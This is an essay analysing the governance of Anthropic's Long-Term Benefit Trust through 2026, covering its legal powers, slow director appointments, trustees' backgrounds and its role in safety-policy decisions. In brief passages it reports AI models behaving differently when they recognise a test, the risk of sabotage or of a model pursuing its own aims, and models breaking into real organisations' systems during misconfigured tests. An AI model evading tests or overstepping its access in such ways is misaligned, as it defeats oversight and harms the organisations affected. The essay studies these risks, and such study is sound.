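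This last commitment affects how much power the trust has in practice. OpenAI's staff had helped to defeat their board, partly because a collapse would have destroyed the value of their equity. Anthropic's staff hold valuable equity too, but some of them joined because of the company's mission, and if enough of them would leave over the trust's abolition, investors would hesitate to vote for it. It is harder to guess what the staff would do if the trust's directors tried to remove a chief executive they admired. The critic in the same discussion accepted that the trust had strong legal powers but worried about this case, and proposed that Amodei tell employees that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not undermine the board either. The critic doubted that he had done so. Such a statement would constrain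 Amodei little unless a conflict arose, but in a conflict it would help the directors considerably.

### Samin's criticism

In late 2025 Mikhail Samin published a long attack on Anthropic's record, part of which concerned the trust. Certain matters needed the approval of 61% of directors or of the preferred stockholders' own director. The list of those matters, in the Investors' Rights Agreement, was unpublished. Samin argued that if it included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's three directors would have less formal power over Amodei than OpenAI's non-profit board had held over Altman.

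The point was sound when he made it. By September 2026 the certificate no longer contained the rule, though loops thinks the agreement probably still gives the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

Samin also argued that a company that must keep raising money will try to please potential investors, whatever votes they hold. He quoted a message in which Amodei, discussing possible investment from Gulf states, conceded that the hope of future rounds could give investors some soft power. On this view, Israel's assurance about Amazon and Google was too narrow, because an investor with no vote can still decline to invest again.

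This kind of soft power is surely real, but it works mainly on executives, and a board majority that owes nothing to investors is a fairly good defence against it. Whether Anthropic had such a defence depends on the directors the trust chose. Samin also wrote that even some people at the company were unsure how much power or expertise the trust and the board had. He did not identify them, so this is weak evidence. If true, it would be a bad sign, because trustees who expect to need employees' support in a crisis would want employees to know what the trust can do.

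### The certificate in October 2026

In October 2026, after Anthropic had amended its certificate ahead of the listing, loops reported that nothing in the new version let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock would end the trust's right to elect directors, but this required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stockholder. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

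Stein-Perlman had partly noticed this in 2024. A footnote to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives a reading in which the Class T stock lasts until the trust agrees to convert it, and Anthropic cannot disempower the trust in the meantime. He said that this "seems crazy", since it clashed with the amendment rules he had just described, and he did not pursue it. A commenter was also puzzled about how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock once the trust had its three directors, and guessed that the bylaws might explain it. None of these readers claimed to be an expert in company law, and TIME, which had also seen the incorporation documents, reported that a supermajority could rewrite the trust's rules. Still, loops's reading removes the clash, because under it the certificate protects the trust's stock while the override applies to the trust itself.

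If that is correct, the certificate offers less protection than it seems to. Stockholders who can amend the trust agreement might be able to replace the trustees, or change how they make decisions, so that the trust consents to give up its stock. The 75% board vote might then never be needed. The risk would depend on how large a vote the trust agreement requires. The lawyers' description of a harmonised process suggests that it uses the certificate's thresholds, including 85% of all voting stock since November 2025, but only the agreement's text could confirm this. The Standard reports that Anthropic's listing filing allows for the possibility that the Class T stock will one day cease to exist.

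Parts of the 2024 argument therefore no longer hold. Amazon and Google could not vote, so they could not have overruled the trust, and the thresholds in the certificate were high enough to satisfy the person who had raised the concern. This also weakens his inference from Anthropic's secrecy, because the first undisclosed terms to come out were better than he had feared. Anthropic had not publicized these figures, which would have helped its case, although anyone could have bought a copy of the certificate from Delaware.

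His point about deterrence still holds, but more narrowly. Trustees have reason to fear a coalition of founders and investors, though little reason to fear a handful of outside investors. They would be most likely to face such a coalition after a decision as drastic as removing the chief executive.

The complaint about publication has changed little. By the summer of 2024, in the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman had reduced his requests to two. He wanted Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the trust quickly, and either to publish the trust agreement or to let someone he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement. He said this was not a high priority, but that it annoyed him when Anthropic bragged about the trust without showing that it worked. More than two years later, loops was still asking for the trust agreement, and for the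 voting agreement that may bind the trust's choice of directors, and hoped that the stock market listing would make both public.

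## May 2024 to summer 2026: the directors and new trustees the trust chose

While outsiders argued over whether stockholders could take away the trust's right to elect directors, the trustees were slow to use it. From November 2024 they could choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but the directors they chose did not make up a majority until April 2026, and one of those directors resigned the following month. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving, and none of the new trustees had made a career in AI safety.

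### The four directors

In May 2024 the trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, whose software moves data between companies' computer systems. Luke Muehlhauser left the board that year, leaving Kreps, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi as its four members.

Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board a year later. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah says the trust chose him for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had run Netflix for over 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. He had also recently given Bowdoin College $50 million to study how AI will change work, relationships and education, research that has more to do with AI's social effects than with whether a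 model is safe to release.

Chris Liddell became the sixth director in February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first administration. Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei praising his record in technology, public service and governance. The company did not say that the trust had elected him, but loops inferred it by elimination. The next appointment supports this inference, because Anthropic then said that the trust's directors made up a majority of the seven-member board, and without Liddell there would have been only three of them.

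That appointee was Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today dates the announcement to 14 April in *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*. Early in his career Narasimhan worked on programmes against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in India, Africa and South America.

Shah's organisation, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, works on the same diseases. Hastings has paid for projects in Kenya and Rwanda, so two of the four directors had interests close to Shah's field. No source shows how the trustees found either man, but a small group without a large staff would naturally start with people whose work it already knew.

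None of the four had worked professionally on AI safety. Narasimhan's experience is perhaps the most relevant, since a drug company must test its products for harm and satisfy a regulator before selling them. Daniela Amodei credited him with helping to develop and win approval for more than 35 new medicines. He has presumably seen bad trial results stop a profitable launch. The comparison has limits because an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better during it.

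Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board supervises, was the only director who had done research on AI safety. If he argued that a worrying test result was harmless, the other directors could not draw on years of work in the field to check his argument. They could ask Anthropic's researchers or hire outsiders, but they would have to know what to ask.

The Standard reports that by October 2026 the board had a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both were independent of management in the sense that the trust, rather than the founders, had put them on the board. They also had general experience of managing risk, but neither had the background to assess a model's safety tests without a lot of help.

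The directors the trust elects can own Anthropic stock, but the trustees cannot. Financial Express reports that Hastings held 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, a form of pay that turns into shares. They were worth about $1.15 million at the 3 December 2026 price, a small amount for a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the listing, and Liddell proposed buying $3 million.

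These holdings are ordinary for company directors, and Hastings would not personally profit from the charitable fund's shares. But Anthropic intended the trust to balance incentives such as stock-based pay, and directors paid in stock still have that incentive even when trustees with no financial stake choose them.

### How late the appointments were

The trust missed the date on which it could first fill a seat at least three times, and the gap grew with each appointment.

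| Seat | Trust could fill it from | Director | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | Kreps, May 2024 | Six to eight months |
| Second | July 2024 | Hastings, May 2025 | About ten months |
| Third | November 2024 | Liddell, February 2026 | About 15 months |
| Fourth | Not known | Narasimhan, April 2026 | Not known |

The fourth seat has no clear starting date because it came from expanding the board from five seats to seven. Anthropic must have created the sixth seat by the time Liddell took it. When Anthropic reported Narasimhan's arrival, it said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The trust had therefore gone about 17 months without the majority it was entitled to.

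Even that figure favors the trustees, because the charter's eight-month countdown to the third seat began in about March 2024. If they knew of it, they had about two years to prepare a majority.

No source reports an explanation from the trust or the company. One likely cause is that too few people were doing the work. All four directors joined when the trust had only three of its five trustees. When Anthropic announced Kreps and Hastings, the trustees were Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, though Paul Christiano had left only the month before Kreps's appointment and could have helped in the search. When Liddell and Narasimhan joined, the trustees were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. All of them had demanding jobs elsewhere.

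This explains some of the delay, but the trustees also controlled the number of trustees and added nobody until a month after Hastings joined the board.

Daniela Amodei's position may have been another cause. Under the original plan for a board of five, the trust's third seat was to be hers. To use its right in November 2024, the trust would have had to either replace the company's president or elect her itself, which would have given it only a nominal majority. Enlarging the board avoided this choice. According to loops, the common stockholders now elect both Amodeis, the preferred stockholders elect Razavi, and the trust has the other four seats. It is unclear which kind of seat Daniela Amodei held in the meantime.

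The delay is easier to defend if the trustees were waiting for this enlargement, because a board with two founders and four directors chosen by the trust may well work better than one on which the president had just lost her seat. But they could have filled the second seat without waiting, since it was available in July 2024 and stayed empty until May 2025.

The trustees may also have felt no urgency. Bahl and Robinson praised Anthropic's leaders when they left, and trustees who share that view have little reason to rush a search for directors who might outvote those leaders. That is reasonable while relations are good, but a search that takes ten months in calm conditions would be too slow in a sudden dispute.

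### Six directors for seven seats

Kreps resigned in May 2026, ending the trust's majority within seven weeks of its start. loops, who linked to Kreps's announcement, presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

| From | Directors chosen by the trust | Other directors | Result if the two groups disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One | Three | Trust's side loses 1–3 |
| Late May 2025 | Two | Three | Trust's side loses 2–3 |
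| February 2026 | Three | Three | Tie |
| 14 April 2026 | Four | Three | Trust's side wins 4–3 |
| May 2026 | Three | Three | Tie |

By September 2026 at the latest, the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote in a tie. If the board had split three to three that month over delaying a new model, with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan for the delay and the Amodeis and Razavi against it, Dario Amodei's extra vote would have defeated the proposal by four to three. The proposal would have failed even without that vote, because a tie is not a majority.

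The extra vote matters more when management needs the board's approval, for instance to issue new stock. Three directors out of six can normally block such a proposal, but not if the chief executive can break the tie. With the seat vacant, the trust's directors therefore lost the power to pass or block a motion unless they could persuade Daniela Amodei or Razavi to join them.

Dario Amodei could not have used his extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because he would have had a conflict of interest. But under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, so three votes out of six would not have been enough if he had stayed in the room and abstained. If he had left, the same three votes would have carried the motion by three to two.

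The default attendance rule would also have caused problems for the trust's directors. Under it, a board with seven seats needs four directors present to act, even if a seat is empty. Four trust directors could have held a valid meeting alone, but if there were only three, the Amodeis and Razavi could have prevented a vote by not attending. Anthropic's bylaws may set different rules.

The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing a fourth director. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops wrote that the trust "should really get on filling" it. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as filling four of the seven seats. The trust did have the right to fill four, but readers could easily have thought it had already done so.

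No source names a successor to Kreps. The Standard's 27 October report on Anthropic's listing documents names Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth director elected by the trust, so the seat was probably still vacant when the company filed publicly, about five months after Kreps left.

Waiting may have done the trust lasting harm. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article from November, the terms for the listed company let the trust elect three directors directly, while a seventh director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders expect to control. Had the trustees replaced Kreps over the summer, they would at least have had a director of their choosing in place when that arrangement began.

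The seat was also vacant while Anthropic prepared its listing. The company filed its first confidential draft in June and amended its charter in September. A board normally has to approve such steps, and the trust's directors did not have a majority on it then. Individual directors' votes are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing vote made a difference. All three of the trust's directors may have supported the terms.

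### New trustees from government, law and economics

Richard Fontaine, who joined the trust in June 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and had served four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said his appointment reflected the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. In the same announcement, Fontaine mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the trust. So the two executives the trust most needs to watch had met a future trustee and had a chance to give their opinion of him, as the consultation rules allow.

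On 21 January 2026 Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined. Robinson had been the trust's most direct tie to effective altruism. Shah credited Bahl and Robinson with helping to build the trust from nothing, including by appointing Kreps and Hastings.

Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute. He had also co-led a California working group on frontier AI models, the most advanced AI systems, which made him the closest to an AI policy specialist of anyone on the trust since Christiano left. He had some connection to the founders' circle, since Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Carnegie in 2024 while Cuéllar led it.

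Ben Bernanke followed on 9 July. He chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize for his research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic said that he would also contribute to its economic research. This fits the trust's advisory role and probably uses his time well, but it means that he helps with the work of a company he is supposed to check, which may make it harder for him to confront it.

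| Trustee | In office | Main field | Experience of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Fontaine | From June 2025 | National security | None evident outside security policy |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Law and international affairs | Co-led California's working group on frontier models |
| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Economics | None evident from his posts |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Physics | Uses AI in his research and has written about its reliability |

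Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. Anthropic said the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way.

Cuéllar's move to a senior job at Anthropic is the clearest problem with independence among the later trustees, although the two jobs did not overlap and a person who admires a company's mission may reasonably want to work for it. The prospect of such a job could influence a trustee in much the same way as the equity that trustees are barred from holding. Nothing public indicates that Cuéllar discussed the post while he was helping to choose directors, or that it affected any of his decisions.

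Courts and regulators often deal with this risk by making officials wait a year or more before working for someone they have overseen. If the trust agreement contains such a rule, the wait was evidently short enough, or easy enough to waive, for Cuéllar to leave in August and take up the post. Matheny had resigned in 2023 to prevent a possible conflict with his work at RAND, so the trustees once applied a rather strict standard to outside jobs, and a job inside Anthropic seems at least as sensitive.

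### Who was the fifth trustee?

Cuéllar's departure left Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the only trustees. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them on 21 October 2026. He filled one of two open places, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

Some reports from the following month nevertheless refer to five trustees. The Associated Press article described "the five trustees" voting their single share as a unit but did not name them. Others were more careful. Financial Express said the trust was "intended to have" five trustees, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, called it "designed to contain five".

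The trust was designed to have five trustees, and the Associated Press probably took its figure from that design. No source names anyone who joined after Stubbs. On the available evidence, the trust had four members and one vacant seat when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It had not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023.

Anthropic was already planning in July to appoint a fifth trustee, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Formally, the trustees make that decision, and within weeks they had another vacancy to fill.

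### A good-governance body or an AI safety body

Anthropic's public description of the trustees changed as the membership did. In 2023 the company listed AI safety first among their fields of expertise, which was accurate while Christiano was a trustee. When Bernanke joined, it described the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and did not mention AI safety.

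The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the trust as "intended to operate" with trustees who have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The word "intended" makes this defensible, but an investor who read it as a description of Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs would have got the wrong impression of their expertise in AI safety.

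Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thezvi, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He thought this mattered because the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left.

He is right about the membership. A good-governance body, in the usual sense, makes sure that a company has capable directors, follows proper procedures and listens to more than its stockholders. Most large companies could use more of this. But Anthropic was founded to address a distinctive danger, that an advanced AI system might do great harm in a way its makers had not foreseen. Spotting that danger early depends on technical argument, often about ambiguous evidence, and good procedures do not help much if nobody involved can tell which evidence is alarming.

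Supporters of the newer trustees can point first to their public standing. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports the argument that a name like Bernanke's makes the trust harder to ignore. As OpenAI's directors found in 2023, legal powers are of little use without outside support. If Bernanke resigned in protest and explained why, newspapers and regulators around the world would pay attention. A little-known alignment researcher might understand the danger better and still fail to convince anyone outside the field.

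But a famous trustee also benefits the company. Bernanke joined the month after Anthropic filed its draft for the listing, when, according to The Next Web, regulators were watching its Mythos model for threats to the banking system. A former central banker's name was likely to reassure both investors and regulators. He is no less independent for that, and he needs Anthropic's favour less than almost anyone, but the appointment would have made sense for the company even if it expected him never to object to anything.

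The second argument is that the trustees' work calls for a range of expertise. Anthropic has said that AI will affect health, security and democratic institutions as well as technology and business, and the trustees' formal duty covers everyone the company's conduct affects. An economist can ask questions about jobs, and a national security expert about sales to governments, that an alignment specialist might not. The first trustees were not especially technical as a group either.

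The strongest argument for choosing Bernanke and Stubbs is probably their distance from the founders' circle. No source reports that either man has ties to the founders like those of the first trustees. Neither relies on people who admire Anthropic for his standing among his peers, so they might find it easier to reject Amodei's case for a risky release.

However, Cuéllar's move shows that this distance can shrink quickly, and the trustees' duty to consult the company about new members also limits it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people to make such consequential choices was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trust still depends on its trustees' character, although they now come from a different social circle.

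Much of the disagreement is about whether the trust or the board needs the technical knowledge. The directors, not the trustees, decide on releases, so a trust of generalists could work well if it put an AI safety researcher on the board. Ordinary business leaders could also be adequate directors if the trust included such a researcher, who would notice if they missed a danger. From 2024 to the listing, both the trustees and the directors were generalists, except for the founders.

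Outside advisers could make up for some of this. Experts who test models for governments or independent institutes could brief the trustees before an important release, and the trustees might be able to pay them by using their right to request resources. It is not public whether they have used the right this way. Such advice is less reliable than having a specialist among the trustees, because the trustees have to realise that they need it and decide whom to believe when the experts disagree.

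Stubbs's background partly answers the criticism. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and according to Kahn he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Its members have to master unfamiliar technical material quickly and give a frank opinion of it, much as a trustee does on receiving a model's safety results a week before its release. He has also written about the difficulty of reproducing research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question, a problem familiar to safety testers.

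He is still a newcomer to AI safety, and one scientist cannot easily replace both a specialist on the trust and one on the board. At the end of October the trustees could have added the missing expertise by appointing a fifth trustee, which they could do without anyone else's permission.

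## 2024 to autumn 2026: the trust's part in decisions that set safety against revenue

No source shows the trust stopping or delaying anything that Anthropic's management wanted to do. Between 2024 and autumn 2026 the company had to weigh safety against revenue several times and often chose caution, but accounts of those decisions barely mention the trustees. The best evidence that they had some influence comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave them little more than a right to be informed and consulted in 2023 but a good deal more by April 2026.

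### The trust's place in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The policy sets out how Anthropic tests its models for catastrophic dangers and what precautions it takes. The first version, from September 2023, required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, and version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept this rule. The board may ignore the trust's advice, although the trustees can replace the directors they elected.

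Paul Christiano influenced the first version directly, though not through the trust. Anthropic (2023) modelled its commitments on a framework that he and ARC Evals, his centre's testing team, were developing, and it consulted them about tests of whether a model could copy itself. Researchers preparing a report for RAND, which Jason Matheny ran, also helped Anthropic work out how to protect its models from theft. Christiano's contribution is the clearest known influence of any trustee on Anthropic's safety rules. He would probably have had this influence without a seat on the trust, since few other people were working on such tests.

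The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy entitled the trustees to receive test results promptly. It also entitled them to a quarterly report on any failures to carry out the policy from the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of it. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic left the final decision on each model to the chief executive and this officer. The two had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust "before moving forward", but didn't need approval from either body. Version 2.2 required regular reports to the board on breaches of the policy, but didn't mention sending them to the trust.

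Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, introduced broader risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. The same two executives decide, and they inform the board and the trust after approving the report. The trustees therefore lost their right under the policy to see the evidence before each release, although the same version gave them their first veto.

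The veto applies when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to a world in which other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, if a rival already sells a model that could help someone build a weapon, Anthropic could argue that holding back an equally helpful model of its own would make the world only slightly safer.

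This is a sensible place for a veto, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to point to its rivals. But the policy doesn't give the trustees the right to decide when that argument has played a major role. Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the trust would be reviewing. After consulting the trust, the board could also amend the policy to remove the veto.

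Two months later, version 3.2 gave the trust three more rights. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Anthropic writes that the change "formalizes" the briefing requirement, so it may already have been briefing the trustees.

The right to an outside review partly makes up for the trustees' lack of technical knowledge. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities, with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust can also ask for a private review. However, if the trustees are concerned about a model due out the next week,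 a 30-day review could finish after its release.

| Version | What the trustees receive | What they can approve or demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Test results; quarterly reports on implementation | Nothing |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Decisions on models and the evidence, before the company goes ahead | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, after executives approve them | Approval of reports that rely heavily on marginal risk |
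| 3.2, April 2026 | Regular briefings as well | Outside reviews on request; approval of the reviewers |

### Earlier changes to the rules

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced its teams to rush. That month's version of the policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. But in the 2023 version, Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, and had envisaged loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency.

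In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed their security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of ordinary users getting around a model's restrictions. This is plausible, but Anthropic should expect some suspicion for changing the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

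The policy required the board to consult the trust about each of these changes. The trustees at the time were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, and no source reports what they advised.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or "delay the deployment of new models", whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the general pledge with narrower ones. For example, if it has an exceptionally capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.

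Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. In the policy, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

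The change probably reduced Anthropic's future burden more than its immediate one, since the company kept the safeguards it already had. But it also removed a requirement that Anthropic was close to facing. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement to make the case. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised.

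Outside opinion was mixed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the loss of the pledge but came to accept the rewrite. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the old rules gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a threshold. They suggested that Anthropic could have required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. This would have given the directors elected by the trust a formal vote on the most important decisions.

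According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and he correctly pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Doing so required only the board's approval and a consultation with the trust. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was one of the directors who had to approve the change, which made an independent opinion from the trustees more valuable.

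The policy required the board to consult the trustees, so they presumably had a chance to object, but what they said is unknown, and Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite does not mention the trust. The directors the trust had elected may have been able to block the change. If Chris Liddell had joined by the day of the vote, they held three of six seats, enough for a tie. In that case, either at least one of them did not oppose the rewrite, or Dario Amodei already had his tie-breaking vote. If Liddell joined afterwards, the other three directors could have approved the rewrite without their votes.

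### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused to relax another set of rules, its limits on how its technology could be used, in a dispute with the US military, CNA reports. President Trump said he was directing the government to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon said it would declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March to stay off what CNA calls a national security blacklist.

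The dispute put Anthropic's government business at risk, and possibly its sales to government contractors, though CNA gives no figure for either. It did not deter investors for long. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February, and it raised more at $965 billion in May.

The Reuters timeline published by CNA does not mention the trust, and no trustee is known to have commented publicly on the dispute. Richard Fontaine, a former Pentagon adviser, would have been the obvious trustee to ask, though a dispute with the Pentagon may have been awkward for him.

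The company does not seem to have needed the trust's protection here, and no source reports that a large investor pressed the board to drop the restrictions and win back the government's business. If one had, the trust could have helped the founders, because the directors it elected would have had little reason to fear that investor.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most capable model at the time, which CNA describes as designed for defensive computer security work. The company limited the preview to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

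The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, though the amount is not public. It also protected the company, because criminals who used the model to attack a bank would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and the anger of regulators. A company without such a trust might well have made the same choice.

The February rewrite, version 3.0, had left the trustees with little formal part in a decision like this. It did not require Anthropic to show them the evidence before a release that fell between two risk reports. Anthropic may have briefed them anyway, and they could have asked for the test results under their separate right to information. No source reports that they asked for the results or urged the company to restrict the model.

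### The summer halt and the call to slow down

In July and August 2026 Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused, for several weeks, the riskier practice tasks on which it trains models, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also disclosed in those months that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

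The halt must have delayed some research, but its effect on revenue is hard to see. Sales in the third quarter were $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He thought this growth was slow by Anthropic's standards and mainly blamed a period in which its models compared less well with its rivals'.

In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic committed to taking one step immediately, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other steps depended on competitors and governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's listing documents, where Anthropic said it would accept the evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. This was also the argument for the February rewrite.

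According to the same documents, Anthropic had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it could not cancel. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two to three years of those payments even if the company earned nothing, and it could have kept selling its existing models during a pause in training. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a pause, at least for a while, and its stated objection to pausing alone was about competition.

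By the summer the trustees had their new rights under version 3.2. The required briefings cover model training and tests of dangerous abilities, so the company should have told them about the halt. They could also have asked for an outside review of the next risk report's account of the break-ins. No source says they asked for the halt or helped with Amodei's proposal. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had left the trust in August for his job at Anthropic, may have dealt with the proposal as an executive.

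### What trustees have said about their work

The trustees have said little in public about their work, and most of their known statements appeared in Anthropic's own announcements. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and that trustees advised the board and executives on critical decisions, but it gave no example of such a decision. Bernanke said the effects of AI would depend partly on the institutions people built around it, and that he would "try to contribute in any way I can". Shah praised Bernanke's independence and judgment.

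The trustees could describe their work in general terms without revealing confidential advice, for instance by saying how often they meet or whether the company has ever changed a plan after hearing from them. Central bankers, as Bernanke once was, regularly publish minutes that record disagreements without revealing market secrets. The trustees may have chosen to stay silent, or the trust agreement may restrict what they can say.

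### Why influence is hard to infer

In three of the four cases, Anthropic gave up something or risked a loss for the sake of caution. This is weak evidence of the trust's influence, because the founders started the company out of concern about the same dangers. They might have restricted Mythos, for example, even without the trust.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 50% chance that the trust is strong, and believes the founders had a 90% chance of restricting Mythos whether the trust was strong or weak. After the restriction, the observer should still put the chance of a strong trust at 50%.

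The dropped pledge is more informative, but how much more depends on what the trustees thought of the rewrite. If a strong trust would have blocked it half the time and a weak trust would never have blocked it, its adoption should lower the chance that the trust is strong from 50% to about 33%. But perhaps the trustees found the rewrite reasonable, as Williams and Freund eventually did. If a strong trust would have accepted it nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 47%. The trustees might also have objected privately and lost, or objected and won the veto over marginal risk as a compromise. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without knowing what the trustees advised.

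A later reviewer of the announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought Anthropic's general counsel was probably wrong in law to say that the company could not have a crisis like OpenAI's. The reviewer still took this assurance as evidence that the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice.

This argument has some merit, since executives who expect no resistance have less reason to compromise. But the general counsel's words are weak evidence of what the trustees would do, and they date from when the trust could fill only one board seat.

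### Can the trust work without a public confrontation?

The Anthropic employee who defended the trust online in 2025 called it a backstop, not a group that manages the company day to day. On this view, nobody should expect to see the trust's influence in ordinary decisions, and executives avoid proposing anything the trustees would find outrageous because they know the trustees will hear about their plans and can replace directors. A critic in the same discussion replied that a backstop works only if the trustees choose directors who would dismiss the chief executive when necessary, and was not convinced that they had.

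The employee reasonably describes how boards and regulators often work. A chief executive may drop a bad idea after a quiet conversation with a director, leaving journalists nothing to report. But the same would be true if the trust had no influence, so the lack of conflict doesn't support the defence. The threat to replace directors must also be believable, and it was less so while the trust was slow to fill its own seats.

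| Decision | Trustees in office | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of the policy, 24 February 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | Two of five or three of six |
| Dispute with the Pentagon, February and March | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | Three of six after Liddell joined |
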